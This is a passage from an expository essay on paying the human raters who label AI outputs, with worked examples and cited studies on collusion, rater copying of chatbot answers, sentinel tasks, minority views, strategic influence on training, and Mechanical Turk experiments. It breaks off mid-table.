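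Jurca and Faltings point out that some raters may not hear of a collusion plan, or may be impossible to contact. They also note that someone has to know who the colluders are if each must play a different part, but a public blog could tell everyone what to do if all of them follow the same rule. "Flag the long ones" is a rule that all colluders can follow, so hiding the peers' identities does little to stop it spreading.

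Raters may coordinate without planning to. Frongillo and colleagues note that features such as a task's category or difficulty naturally influence how well-meaning people turn their experience into a judgement. Raters who share a habit of distrusting long answers are already coordinating, even if they don't know it.

Another proposed solution is to make honesty the best-paid equilibrium so that raters will choose it, as the fines of Kong and colleagues and the disagreement mechanism are designed to do. These mechanisms guarantee only that honesty pays better than other uses of the same signal, which deters constant reports but not reports based on shared cues such as length. The solution also relies on raters finding the best-paid equilibrium, and wherever length pays more than honesty, those raters would base their reports on length.

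### Which equilibrium raters learn

Models of learning, such as the *replicator dynamics* that Shnayder and colleagues simulated, predict where raters end up if they gradually switch to strategies that earn more. In the running example under Miller and colleagues' method, raters shift from always answering "not harmful" to answering honestly only if more than 69% of them are honest at the start.

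To compare schemes on realistic data, Shnayder and colleagues fitted a model to each of their 104 peer-grading questions and started simulated populations from 100 random mixtures of strategies. Among schemes suited to a few raters per item, correlated agreement led to honesty from the widest range of starting mixtures. They concluded that schemes that compare several tasks avoid uninformative equilibria much better than single-task schemes.

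Single-task schemes may do better in some settings. Frongillo and colleagues found that a threshold can be stable even under agreement pay if raters' impressions fall into two well-separated groups and the threshold lies between them. Agreement pay might therefore work when outputs are either plainly harmful or harmless, but not when they include a continuous range of borderline cases.

Feng, Yu and Chen (2022), in *Peer Prediction for Learning Agents*, prove a result about two raters who label outputs one at a time. Each rater earns 1 unit for matching the peer's current label and loses 1 for matching the peer's previous label. Raters can answer honestly, swap the two labels, or always give the same label, and they favour whichever option would have earned the most so far.

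A rater who always gives the same answer, such as "harmful", gains 1 unit whenever the peer gives it too, then loses 1 on the next output, so the total never rises above 1, however many outputs they label. Raters can earn ever larger totals if both are honest or both swap. Feng and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the two raters eventually settle on one of these strategies together.

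The proof requires, among other things, that each kind of agreement be more common than either kind of disagreement. The running example fails this condition because the two raters both flag the same 8% of outputs, while the first flags another 12% alone. If the raters caught 90% of harmful outputs, they would meet it, since both would flag the same 17% and the first would flag another 9% alone. The proof may therefore not apply to rare, hard-to-spot harms, where a payer most needs it.

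Assuming that raters learn well does not rule out collusion either, even by the common standard of *no regret*, which means that in the long run a rater does no worse on average than with the best single option in hindsight. Suppose both raters alternate between "harmful" and "not harmful" without looking at the outputs. Each rater's label always matches the other's current label and never the other's previous one, so each earns 1 unit every time after the first. Honesty would have earned them about 0, so neither has any regret. Feng and colleagues prove that every mechanism that uses a fixed number of past reports allows some collusion of this kind.

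None of these models of learning gives raters a shared cue to follow. When length is added as a cue to the replicator dynamics under Dasgupta and Ghosh's scheme, the 13.8% found earlier becomes a tipping point. If fewer raters than that start out judging by length, honesty earns more and judging by length dies out, but if more do, it spreads to everyone. The outcome then depends on what raters do when they first arrive, which a payer can influence through training and instructions but can't infer from how often they agree.

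## Raters who copy an AI model's answers

A chatbot gives raters a shared cue without their having to arrange one. In a few seconds, each rater can paste an output into a chatbot and ask whether it is harmful. Unlike length, the chatbot's answer is also correlated with harm, so copying it can be profitable even when no other rater does so.

Suppose a chatbot in the running example is as accurate as a rater, flagging 60% of harmful outputs and 10% of harmless ones. Chatbots answer partly at random, so a rater who asks gets the opposite of its usual verdict 3% of the time. Under Dasgupta and Ghosh's scheme, which pays for agreement beyond chance, two raters who copy the chatbot average 0.283 units each, compared with 0.08 for two honest raters. A single copier among honest raters earns 0.075, whereas a single rater who judges by length earns nothing. Copying becomes more profitable than honesty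 once 2.3% of raters do it, compared with 13.8% for judging by length. If examining an output takes effort worth 0.04 units, copying is more profitable than honesty even for the first rater who tries it.

When raters copy a chatbot's answers, the company paying them could have gotten the same labels directly from the chatbot for much less. The company also doesn't learn where people disagree with the chatbot.

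### How common copying is

Cox reported in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (2026) that contractors hired to improve OpenAI's models have lost their jobs for using AI. One contractor told him that people were "let go for it all the time", and another shared what appeared to be their own termination letter. The contractors' projects can involve more than ten thousand people. Mercor, which employed two of his sources, said that its contracts forbid using language models to complete projects and that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has done so.

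According to an internal document, detection software is unreliable, so reviewers checking for AI use should instead judge the overall pattern of signs, including repetitive words, AI-style punctuation and very fast work. Only speed would help with a rater who just picks "harmful" or "not harmful", since a label has no writing style.

Cox gives no rate of AI use. The best direct measurement comes from Prolific, a platform that recruits people for online studies. In *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) matched the ChatGPT histories of 408 weekly users with 712,930 of their Prolific submissions. While 68% of the users had used ChatGPT for a submission at least once, it contributed to only 1% of submissions. That share did not detectably rise between December 2022 and February 2026. About half of the assisted submissions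 involved choices, ratings or exact answers, which Prolific's AI detector does not cover.

Researchers approved 99.6% of the assisted submissions for payment, including all 60 that had a payment decision and came from tasks whose instructions clearly prohibited AI, so workers risked little by using it. The most frequent 5% of AI users produced 64% of the assisted submissions, so a project that recruited several of them could have a much higher rate than 1%. The 1% rate excludes help from other chatbots, which most of these workers also used, but it may still be too high for workers in general, because the study included only weekly ChatGPT users, who probably use AI more than average.

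Estimates for written answers are often higher. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) checked 250 people's survey responses for signs such as pasted text. They suspected AI use in under 10% of responses on Prolific and over 80% on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, though they could not confirm this. For *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) surveyed researchers, and 44 of the 100 who had collected written answers from online workers said they had seen AI-generated ones. None of these studies measured AI use among the contractors who label outputs for AI companies. Sehgal's group found that AI assistance was more common in longer and better-paid studies, so companies that offer long, well-paid projects may see more of it.

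### Scoring what the chatbot can't explain

Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, propose a score computed from labels alone. The payer gets its own labels from a chatbot and rewards raters only for agreement with each other that the chatbot's labels don't explain.

1. The payer has a chatbot label the outputs, or a sample of them, and groups the outputs by the chatbot's label.
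2. Within each group, it scores raters by correlated agreement, taking both the bonus task and the penalty task from that group.
3. It averages the results within each group and weights each group by its share of the outputs.

If the chatbot always gave the same verdict, copiers would earn nothing, just as raters who judge by length earn nothing when the payer groups outputs by length. The average scores with the 3% variation are as follows.

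| What two raters do | Ordinary score | Conditioned score |
|---|---|---|
| Both report honestly | 0.080 | 0.063 |
| One reports honestly, one copies | 0.075 | 0.013 |
| Both copy | 0.283 | 0.048 |
| Both flag if either they or the chatbot would | 0.242 | 0.069 |

Raters now earn less by copying the AI model's answers than by answering honestly, whether one rater copies or both do. But raters who combine their own judgement with the model's still earn slightly more than honest raters.

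Zhang and colleagues prove separate results for these two kinds of cheating. They call a strategy *naive* if a rater reports honestly on some outputs and answers the rest without using their own judgement, for instance by copying or guessing. Honesty pays more than any naive strategy if, within the groups, the labels of two honest raters are more strongly correlated than those of two copiers or those of an honest rater and a copier.

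They need two stronger assumptions to rule out every strategy, up to a small error. Once the payer knows its own chatbot's label, a copied answer must add almost no information about the truth. Two copied answers must also be almost independent of each other given the truth and the payer's label. The 3% variation violates these assumptions, which is why the strategy in the last row of the table beats honesty. Zhang and colleagues consider such combinations unrealistic, since a rater who forms a judgement first has already done the work. They also assume that outputs look alike in advance and that careful judgements are related to the chatbot's answers only through the truth.

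### Tests with real labels and simulated copiers

Zhang and colleagues tested the assumptions on two existing datasets. In one, five Mechanical Turk workers judged whether each of 3,459 social media comments was hateful, offensive or toxic. The other had 10,461 comparisons of two model answers, each rated by two ordinary raters and two experts. Five language models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, labelled the same items three times.

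The stronger assumptions failed because copied answers stayed correlated even when the payer used the same model. The condition for naive strategies mostly held. Human labels were more strongly correlated than copied ones in 99 of 100 combinations of models and questions when the payer used the same model as at least one of the two copiers. The exception was GPT-4 on the comparisons, where the correlation was 0.256 for two copiers and 0.225 for two people. These figures are twice the average score.

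The running example would also fail if the chatbot gave the opposite of its usual verdict 10% of the time instead of 3%. Two copiers would then earn 0.096 units each, while two honest raters would earn 0.069 each. The payer could fix this by asking the chatbot several times about each output and using its most common answer.

Zhang and colleagues then replaced some of the real raters with simulated cheaters. Some copied an AI model, some guessed, and some nearly always gave the most common label. Each kind made up as much as 20% of the raters. The table gives the chance that a randomly chosen real rater scored higher than a randomly chosen cheater when both the copiers and the payer used GPT-4. An uninformative score would give 50%.

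| Question | Plain agreement | Correlated agreement | Conditioned score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful? | 66% | 84% | 85% |
| Offensive? | 80% | 92% | 94% |
| Toxic? | 60% | 89% | 91% |
| Which answer is better? | 65% | 70% | 85% |

Conditioning helped most with comparisons, the task that companies use to train reward models. In the worst tenth of those simulations, correlated agreement gave 43% or less, so cheaters tended to outscore real raters, while the conditioned score fell only to 77%. But when copiers used a small model called Phi, a standard statistical method that estimates each rater's error rates did better on comparisons, reaching 97% against 93% for the conditioned score.

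Labelling half of the items with AI was enough to beat ordinary correlated agreement in all but one case. But some real raters still scored below the average cheater, so a low score is weak grounds for dismissing a rater. The simulations treated all the original raters as honest, and they don't show how people would behave if their pay depended on this score.

### When raters use a different model

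Conditioning on the answers of the payer's chatbot removes only the agreement between raters that those answers predict. Suppose the raters in the running example copy a second chatbot that is equally accurate but whose mistakes are unrelated to those of the payer's chatbot. Conditioning then lowers the score for joint copying only from 0.283 to 0.268, while the score for honest raters still drops to 0.063. A rater who copies alone earns 0.060, almost as much as an honest rater.

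Real models share many mistakes, so the payer's labels would usually remove more than this. But Zhang and colleagues found that copied answers often stayed clearly correlated with human labels when the payer used a different model. Before any conditioning, GPT-4's labels correlated more strongly with an expert's than two experts' labels did with each other. A payer who didn't anticipate that raters would copy GPT-4 could therefore have mistaken the copiers for unusually good raters.

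If the payer has a list of models that raters might be using, Zhang and colleagues suggest calculating each rater's score once with each model's labels and keeping the lowest. Honest raters should do reasonably well on every score, while copiers should do badly on the one that uses their model's labels. The method worked in simulations where copiers chose between two models and the payer had labels from both, but it doesn't offer the same protection against a model missing from the list.

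They add that copiers are less of a problem if each uses a different model, because their answers then agree less and ordinary methods can identify the copiers. This depends on the models making different mistakes, but the errors of the nine AI judges mentioned earlier were highly correlated.

More accurate models leave less for honest raters to add. If the payer's chatbot caught 98% of harmful outputs and falsely flagged 2% of harmless ones, two honest raters would average only 0.009 units each. Zhang and colleagues designed the method for questions on which human judgement is still the standard. They warn that if AI does much better than people, any remaining agreement between raters may no longer reflect the truth.

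### Why effort becomes expensive

Observing the truth would not solve this problem. Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, consider raters who see an AI's suggested answer before giving their own. The suggestion is wrong with probability p. A rater chooses an effort e between 0 and 1, at a cost of c(e), and corrects a wrong suggestion with probability q(e). The final answer is then correct with probability

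1 − p(1 − q(e)).

If the payer gives a bonus R for each correct answer, a little more effort raises the expected bonus by R · p · q′(e) and the cost by c′(e), where the primes mark rates of change. The rater stops where the two are equal, so sustaining effort e requires

R = c′(e) / (p · q′(e)).

The bonus grows in proportion to 1/p because effort matters only when the AI is wrong. For example, let q(e) = e and c(e) = e²/2, so that R = e/p. If the AI is wrong 2% of the time and the payer wants an effort of 0.5, the bonus must be 0.5/0.02 = 25 units for every correct answer. The rater earns 24.75 units per output on average, but would earn 24.50 by accepting every suggestion unread. The payer spends nearly 25 units per output to create a difference of 0.25 in the rater's expected pay, and can't recover the rest through fines because payments are assumed to be nonnegative.

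Yin and colleagues prove that if payment is linear in the number of correct answers, sustaining a given effort costs at least on the order of 1/p. For every other rule based only on accuracy, they give a lower bound on the cost that grows with the logarithm of 1/p when raters maximise expected money. This bound also goes to infinity as p approaches zero, but much more slowly.

The proof of the second bound assumes that one fixed rule must sustain the effort at every error rate. A payer who knows the error rate can pay less. In the example, a bonus of 41 units for rating a batch of 50 outputs without a mistake also makes an effort of 0.5 the best choice, and costs only about 0.50 units per output. However, the payer has to check all 50 outputs, and raters who make the effort still go unpaid about 40% of the time.

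Yin and colleagues say their theorems cover payments for agreeing with other raters, because they treat peers' behaviour as random variation unrelated to the rater's own work. This assumption makes agreement pay look more effective than it is if peers see the same AI suggestion. On a yes-or-no question, a rater who corrects the AI will disagree with any peer who accepted its mistake. If peers correct only half of the mistakes, correcting one makes agreement no more likely, so no bonus for agreement could make the effort worthwhile.

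### Planting the AI's mistakes

Yin and colleagues' remedy is to make the AI wrong more often where the payer can check. With probability ρ, the payer turns an output into a *sentinel task* by showing the rater a suggestion that it knows to be wrong. The rater earns a bonus b for correcting it. A rater who can't tell which tasks are sentinels, and who maximises expected money, chooses the effort at which

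ρ · b · q′(e) = c′(e).

The AI's error rate no longer appears in the formula, which in the example becomes e = ρ · b. If one task in ten is a sentinel (ρ = 0.1), a bonus of b = 5 units is enough for an effort of e = 0.5.

| Bonus for | Size of bonus | Average pay per output | Outputs checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each correct answer | 25 | 24.75 | All |
| Each batch of 50 without a mistake | 41 | 0.50 | All |
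| Each planted mistake corrected | 5 | 0.25 | One in ten |

Planted mistakes are more useful than ordinary gold questions for detecting raters who copy the AI. The AI would answer 98% of those questions correctly, so a rater who accepts every suggestion would pass nearly all of them.

The payer can make sentinels by altering the AI's suggestions or by reusing real mistakes that people have already corrected. Altered suggestions are easier to produce in large numbers, but raters may learn to recognise them if they don't resemble the AI's usual mistakes. Real mistakes are harder to recognise as sentinels, but the payer needs a supply of them. Yin and colleagues tested the method with simulated raters who follow the model, so it is unclear how well people would find the sentinels.

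The payer must know the right answer to every sentinel. For example, it could plant an invented court case in a legal answer, knowing that a careful rater should object. But if nobody can say whether a piece of withheld medical advice would have hurt someone, the payer can't plant a verdict it knows to be mistaken.

The payer must also control the AI that raters use, because the payer can't alter suggestions from a chatbot that raters consult secretly. Yin and colleagues instead propose selecting tasks that the AI gets wrong, though this can make the mix of tasks less representative. The payer would also have to know which chatbot the raters use, and replace the tasks whenever a newer model can solve them.

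## Raters who disagree honestly or want to influence the model

Raters who copy a chatbot misreport to save effort, but careful raters can have reasons to misreport too. Most of their peers may judge harm by a different standard, or the raters may want the trained model to behave in a certain way. If standards differ, it also isn't obvious what an honest report is.

### Three questions about harm

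Suppose a chatbot writes a joke about a religion, and 20% of people find the joke harmful. A company could ask a rater who finds it harmful three different questions.

| Question | What would settle it | Her honest answer |
|---|---|---|
| "Do you find this harmful?" | Her own opinion | Yes |
| "Does it break this written policy?" | A ruling by the people who wrote the policy | Whatever the policy implies |
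| "Would most people find it harmful?" | A large poll | No |

The question about the policy suits peer prediction best because it has the same answer for all raters. When two raters disagree, at least one has made a mistake or the policy is unclear. Raters who dislike a rule can still apply it correctly.

The question about most people also has one answer, and a minority rater can give it honestly. But the company learns little from it, since an output that offends 2% of people gets the same answer as one that offends 40%. Asking what percentage of people an output offends would tell the company more and could restore the original guarantee. The company would pay a random sample of people a flat fee for their own opinions, then pay raters under the quadratic rule for predicting what a randomly drawn member of the sample said. The company sees that person's answer, so honest predictions are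 strictly best whatever the other raters do.

When a question asks for the rater's own opinion, each rater has their own true answer, which nobody else can check. The company doesn't know what share of people hold each opinion. *Users as Annotators* (Cai and Li, 2025) defines the target for comparisons as the share of the whole population that prefers one response to the other. A minority rater's honest answer is therefore a correct observation of one member of that population, even though most peers contradict it.

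### What honesty costs a minority rater

Suppose 80% of raters hold one view of harm, 20% hold the opposite view, and the two groups disagree about every output in a batch. Each group flags half of the outputs as harmful, and no rater makes mistakes.

Under Dasgupta and Ghosh's scheme with a random peer, an honest minority rater matches the peer on 20% of shared outputs. Labels for two different outputs match half the time, so she earns 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3 units on average. If she reports the majority's view instead, she earns 0.8 − 0.5 = +0.3. Once every minority rater does this, all raters earn 0.5 units on average, and the company sees them agree on every shared output.

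The scheme assumes that raters' labels are positively correlated, but here the minority rater and a random peer flag only 10% of outputs in common, while she alone flags 40%. Agarwal, Mandal and colleagues (2020), in *Peer Prediction with Heterogeneous Users*, expect the assumption to hold for most reasonable differences between raters when there are two labels. That is plausible if raters differ in skill, but not if they hold opposite views.

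Contested outputs would usually be a small part of a batch, which changes the direction in which raters lie. Suppose they make up 10% of the batch, and everyone agrees that the rest are harmless. Honest raters then flag 5% of outputs overall, so flagging an output pays whenever more than 5% of peers would flag it. A majority rater who finds a contested output harmless knows that 20% of peers will flag it, and earns +0.15 by flagging it too, compared with −0.15 for honestly leaving it unflagged. Minority raters have an even stronger reason to flag what the majority flags. If raters know each other's views, they will flag everything that anyone might object to.

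*Incentives for Subjective Evaluations with Private Beliefs* (Radanovic and Faltings, 2015) proves that no mechanism can make honesty a strict equilibrium for every mixture of raters with different standards. In the example, a majority rater who finds an output harmful expects 80% of peers to flag it, and so does a minority rater who finds it harmless. If the payer can't tell them apart, the same report earns both the same expected pay. No formula can then make "harmful" strictly better for one and "not harmful" strictly better for the other, so at best each rater expects the same pay for an honest report as for the opposite one.

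### Disagreement or carelessness?

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, cite noise rates above 20% in many preference datasets. They also argue that a comparison of two responses typically has no true label, because annotators may legitimately prefer different ones, so some of this "noise" may be honest disagreement. The TikTok study mentioned earlier found much more disagreement on contested topics than on clear-cut ones.

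An agreement rate alone can't show which kind of disagreement a company has. In the example above, two randomly chosen raters agree on 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of outputs. Two raters who share one standard but each make random mistakes on 20% of outputs also agree on 68%. The company can tell the cases apart by comparing particular pairs of raters. Raters with opposite views always agree with some colleagues and never with others, whereas raters who make random mistakes agree with every colleague 68% of the time. The company could also ask the same rater to rate an output twice.

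Cai and Li run into the same ambiguity with ordinary ChatGPT users, who are sometimes shown two responses and asked to choose one. They propose taking the responses from a stronger and a weaker model, and treating users who choose the stronger model more often as more attentive. In their formula, a user with attentiveness η chooses the stronger model with probability

1/2 + η(μ − 1/2),

where μ is how often a fully attentive user would choose it. A user who chooses it 60% of the time might be fully attentive with μ = 0.6, or might be paying attention only a fifth of the time with μ = 1. Their main analysis assumes that μ is known and the same for everyone. A careful user who likes the weaker model's style, and so prefers its responses half the time, would look exactly like someone tossing a coin. They suggest grouping users when μ differs between them.

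### Matching and grouping raters

One fix is to draw each rater's peer from people who share the rater's view. The minority rater in the example then earns 1 − 0.5 = +0.5 units for honesty and −0.5 for reporting the majority's view. But the payer must know who holds which view, and characteristics such as age or country are only a rough guide. If 60% of the peers in her group share her view, honesty earns her +0.1. If fewer than half do, reporting the majority's view again pays her more than honesty.

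Matching raters by their answers also weakens the protection that random pairing gives against collusion. A few friends who flag every long output would look like a minority with its own standard, and the payer would pair them with each other.

Agarwal and colleagues keep random pairing and change what counts as a match.

1. The payer collects labels from raters who share enough outputs for their answers to be compared.
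2. It puts two raters in the same group if their labels are related to other raters' labels in nearly the same way.
3. For each pair of groups, it estimates which combinations of labels occur more often on the same output than on different outputs.
4. It picks a random peer and applies correlated agreement, counting those combinations as matches.

In the example, a minority rater's "harmful" now matches a majority rater's "not harmful", and honest raters in both groups earn 0.5 units. The same idea works for grades. If some students give only A or E, the payer might learn that their A matches an accurate grader's B.

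Grouping reduces what the payer must learn but makes the guarantee approximate. With 100 raters, the payer would need a table for each of 4,950 pairs, but ten groups need only 55 tables, including one for each group with itself. Whatever joint strategy the raters use, none can earn more than honest reporting would pay plus the sum of two errors, one from treating everyone in a group as alike and one from estimating the tables. More data can make the estimation error as small as the payer likes, but reducing the grouping error requires more groups.

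Agarwal and colleagues measured the grouping error on eight datasets, with 10 to 766 workers and two to four labels. The tasks included identifying dog breeds and assessing websites for copyright infringement. When there were 15% as many groups as workers, an average worker could have gained less than 20% of expected pay by lying. The test shows that real workers can be grouped, but the researchers used known answers to estimate each worker's error pattern, so it doesn't cover payers who lack those answers. It also doesn't cover raters who disagree about values.

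For yes-or-no questions, the determinant mechanism already treats both groups alike, because its average payment ignores the sign of the correlation.

| Scheme | Minority rater is honest | She always reports the majority's view | What the payer must know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dasgupta and Ghosh, random peer | −0.3 | +0.3 | Nothing about groups |
| Dasgupta and Ghosh, peer from her group | +0.5 | −0.5 | Each rater's view in advance |
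| Correlated agreement with learned groups | +0.5 | +0.5 | Enough shared labels to find the groups |
| Determinant mechanism, four outputs | +0.25 | +0.25 | Nothing about groups |

The impossibility result predicts the ties in the last two rows. A minority rater who consistently reverses her labels looks just like a majority rater. But she gains nothing by reversing them, and she would have to work out the majority's view of every output.

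Radanovic and Faltings accept such ties and aim for *consistency*, meaning that a rater always gives the same report after the same private judgement. Honest raters meet this standard, as do raters who always swap the labels. The mechanism also asks each rater to predict peers' labels, and it compares the rater's own answers across outputs.

These repairs don't determine whose standard the model should follow. Kong and Schoenebeck's mechanisms for experts can't determine that either, because two people who disagree about a joke may predict each other's opinions perfectly.

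### Same standard, different expectations

Raters may also apply the same standard but disagree about how common harm is. This problem is easier, but Miller and colleagues' payments can still fail because they use the same set of forecasts for every rater.

In Witkowski and Parkes (2012), *Peer Prediction without a Common Prior*, the payer asks the rater to predict the peer's judgement before and after seeing the item. If the predicted chance of a "harmful" judgement rises, the payer infers that the rater judged the item "harmful", and if it falls, "not harmful". A strictly proper rule scores both predictions against the peer's judgement, which the payer also infers. In the running example, a rater whose prediction rises from 20% to 40% has in effect flagged the output.

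The payer needs the earlier prediction because raters with opposite judgements can make the same later prediction. In the paper's example, a buyer who thinks 70% of cameras are good, and is disappointed with hers, puts the chance that the next buyer will be pleased at 34%. A buyer who thinks only 6% are good, and is pleased with hers, gives the same figure. In a second version of the mechanism, the rater gives a label instead of the later prediction, and the payer must know a minimum amount by which a rater's judgement changes her prediction.

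Radanovic and Faltings avoid predictions by using other outputs as examples. If a rater says "harmful", the payer finds two other outputs that somebody labelled "harmful" and takes one further label for each. The rater earns

½ + M₁ − ½M₂,

where M₁ is 1 if the further label on the first of these outputs matches the peer's label on the rater's own output, and M₂ is 1 if the two further labels match each other. Otherwise they are 0. In the running example, this averages 0.64 when the peer says "harmful" and 0.84 when the peer doesn't, exactly what Miller and colleagues would pay for the same report. The payer never calculates a forecast.

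The payer avoids favouring common labels by paying only when a random sample of other outputs contains every label at least twice. In the running example, a sample of four outputs, the minimum for a yes-or-no question, meets this condition only 15% of the time, while a sample of twenty meets it 93% of the time.

Both mechanisms need raters to form their judgements in the same way, and they fail differently when raters don't. Under Witkowski and Parkes's method, a minority rater who finds a contested output harmful honestly predicts a 50% chance of a flag before seeing the output and 20% after. She earns full pay for accuracy, but the payer records her judgement as "not harmful" because her prediction fell. Under Radanovic and Faltings's method, she lies because saying "not harmful" earns her 0.83 units on average and saying "harmful" earns 0.61.

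### Raters with a stake in the model

All these calculations assume that raters care only about money. A rater may also want the model to be stricter about religion, or friendlier to a political party. *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning* (Hao and Duan, 2024) compares such raters to users who give a score of 0 or 10 to pull an average towards their real opinion.

For example, a company averages three raters' probabilities of harm. Two raters report 0.3, and the third believes the probability is 0.6. Her honest report would make the average 0.4, but a report of 1 would make it 0.53, which is closer to what she believes.

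Payment can hold her back. Suppose the company could score her against the truth with the quadratic rule, at B dollars per unit. Moving the average from 0 to 1 would be worth v dollars to her, and there are n raters. Reporting q instead of her belief p gains her v(q − p)/n in influence and costs her B(q − p)² in expected pay. Her best report is

q = p + v/(2nB),

or 1 if that is lower. With three raters, v = $0.30 and B = $0.50, she reports 0.70 instead of 0.60. To reduce the exaggeration to one percentage point, the company would have to raise B to $5. In the running example, her average pay would then rise from about $0.44 to $4.40 per output. The company could subtract a fixed amount, but she would then sometimes owe it money.

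No finite B removes the exaggeration completely. For a small lie, the rater's gain is proportional to the lie and the expected loss in pay is proportional to its square, so a small enough lie always benefits the rater. If the company hires more raters, each has less influence and needs a smaller B, but the total it pays stays the same.

With yes-or-no labels, a large enough payment can stop a rater from lying to influence the model. Under Dasgupta and Ghosh's scheme in the running example, hiding a flag costs a rater 0.40 units and adding a false one costs her 0.10. If changing a label is worth 5 cents to her, a unit must be worth at least 12.5 cents to stop her from hiding flags and at least 50 cents to stop her from adding false ones.

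The minority rater in the contested batch loses 0.6 units per output by reporting honestly, so she stays honest only if she values her influence more than that. If the company raises its rates to deter exaggeration, her loss grows and she has less reason to report her disagreement.

### Paying with influence

Hao and Duan propose paying raters in influence instead of money. The company takes a weighted average of their reports, and after each round it multiplies a rater's weight by

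1 − α · (average squared error of the reports),

where α sets how quickly weights change. The squared error is the quadratic rule again, so a rater who wants the largest possible weight should report honestly. With α = 0.5 and a belief of 0.6, an honest report multiplies her weight by 0.88 on average, and a report of 1 multiplies it by 0.80. After ten such outputs in separate rounds, honesty leaves her with an expected weight 2.6 times as large.

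They compare the company's total squared error with that of the single most accurate rater. The gap can grow in proportion to the number of rounds under simple averaging, but under their scheme it grows at most in proportion to the square root of that number, so the average gap per round shrinks to zero.

However, the scheme needs the truth, which the 2024 version gets from customers' later experience. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (Hao and Duan, 2026) extends the scheme and uses examples such as traffic reports, which a platform can later check against road sensors. Hao and Duan note that generic crowdsourcing tasks lack such a check. If a company used peers' reports instead, raters in the minority would lose influence for disagreeing.

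The proof also assumes that raters value weight for its own sake. A rater who wants to change the model could gain weight by reporting honestly, then use it to back an extreme report in the last round, when she has no future weight to lose.

### Training methods that resist strategic raters

In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) study raters who care about the finished model. They call a training method *strategyproof* if honesty is a dominant strategy for every rater, though another strategy may do equally well. They show that two existing methods for combining diverse preferences are not strategyproof.

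In one example, a company chooses between two behaviours for its model. Behaviour A has 0.5 directness and 0.5 warmth, while B has 0.75 directness and no warmth. One rater values only directness, and the other values only warmth. If both are honest, A's total value is 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 and B's is 0.75, so the company trains the model to do A. But if the first rater pretends to dislike warmth as much as she likes directness, her reported value for A falls to 0. A's apparent total is then 0.5, so the company chooses B. The first rater's true value rises from 0.5 to 0.75, and the second rater's falls from 0.5 to 0.

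Money could prevent this lie even though the question has no correct answer. Kleine Buening and colleagues mention several designs based on Vickrey-Clarke-Groves payments, which charge each participant for the loss their report causes the others. The first rater would pay nothing if she reported honestly and 0.5 if she lied, so lying would leave her worse off by 0.25. But the company would have to charge the people it hires, and the charges would give them no reason to read the outputs carefully.

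Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that without payments, any strategyproof method can, in the worst case, produce a model with only 1/k of the best model's value to a group of k raters, however many comparisons they supply. With five raters, the model might provide only a fifth of the possible value. The proof relies on a classic voting theorem, by which a strategyproof rule must either let one fixed voter decide or always choose between the same two options.

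Their method therefore leaves raters a small incentive to lie. It estimates each rater's tastes separately, takes the median weight on each feature, and chooses the model that does best under the most pessimistic estimates consistent with the data. If a third rater shares the second's taste for warmth, the median weight on warmth is 1 whether the first rater reports 0 or −1. The most a rater can gain by lying shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons each rater makes. This holds only if the comparisons cover every kind of behaviour the model might end up with and the company can adjust each feature of the model independently.

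Hao and Duan find that a median fails to encourage honesty in their setting, because each rater wants the company to select their report. The raters all end up reporting the same number, which may be nobody's opinion. Whether a median encourages honesty therefore depends on whether raters want credit for the result or want it to be close to their own view.

A median also ignores how strongly people feel. Suppose 80% of raters slightly enjoy a kind of joke, with a weight of +0.1, and 20% find it deeply hurtful, with a weight of −1. The average weight is −0.12, so the group would be better off without these jokes. But the median is +0.1, so the model keeps telling them no matter how many raters the company hires.

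## What paid participants did in experiments

The calculations so far assume that raters work out which report earns the most. In experiments, some participants did learn within minutes to coordinate on false reports that paid well. Others reported more honestly under a payment formula that nobody had explained to them. None of these experiments paid people to rate language-model outputs, so they are only indirect evidence about the raters AI companies hire.

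### A game in which lying took no effort

In *Trick or Treat* (2014), Gao, Mao and colleagues ran the first controlled online experiment on a peer prediction mechanism, using Mechanical Turk workers. The researchers explained the mechanism with a Halloween story. Some children visit a house where either 20% or 70% of the candies are M&M's, with equal probability, and the rest are gummy bears. Each child secretly receives one random candy. A clown then asks each child which candy they got and pays them based on their claim and the other children's claims.

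The signal is the candy a player receives, and the report is the candy the player claims to have received. A player who receives M&M's should expect a 59% chance that another player did too, and a player who receives gummy bears should expect a 66% chance that another player also received gummy bears.

In the first treatment, groups of three played 20 rounds together. The payment depended on the claim of one other player, chosen at random.

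| Player's claim | Other player claims M&M's | Other player claims gummy bears |
|---|---|---|
| M&M's | $1.50 | $0.10 |
| Gummy bears | $0.30 | $1.20 |

Each player received the average of these payments plus $1. If the others are honest, a player with gummy bears can expect $0.90 for reporting gummy bears and $0.57 for claiming M&M's. Honesty is therefore an equilibrium, and it pays $0.91 on average. But three players who always claim M&M's earn $1.50 each.

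All three players used that strategy in 8% of games at the start and in about 46% by the end. Only about 5% of games ended with all three players reporting honestly. A third of the players claimed M&M's throughout, and another third switched to doing so during the game.

In such small groups, one player could easily change which claim paid the others more. When one player always claims M&M's and another is honest, the third expects to earn $1.04 by falsely claiming M&M's and $0.60 by truthfully claiming gummy bears. In a large pool with random pairing, one such player would make almost no difference. Players also saw a summary of the others' claims after every round, which raters normally don't see.

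The second treatment paid only for agreement, $1.50 for a match and $0.10 otherwise. Gao and colleagues hoped that paying the same for both constant claims would make it harder for players to coordinate. More players started out honest, 32% compared with 16% in the first treatment, but 36% of games ended with everyone claiming gummy bears and fewer than 4% with everyone honest. Gummy bears were slightly more common, at 55% of candies, and some players said afterwards that they had noticed this and used it to coordinate.

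### Making constant claims unprofitable

The next two treatments used groups of four, and each participant's payment depended on the claims of all three other members. Jurca and Faltings had designed payments of this kind to resist collusion.

| Others who claim M&M's | Treatment 3: claim M&M's | Treatment 3: claim gummy bears | Treatment 4: claim M&M's | Treatment 4: claim gummy bears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
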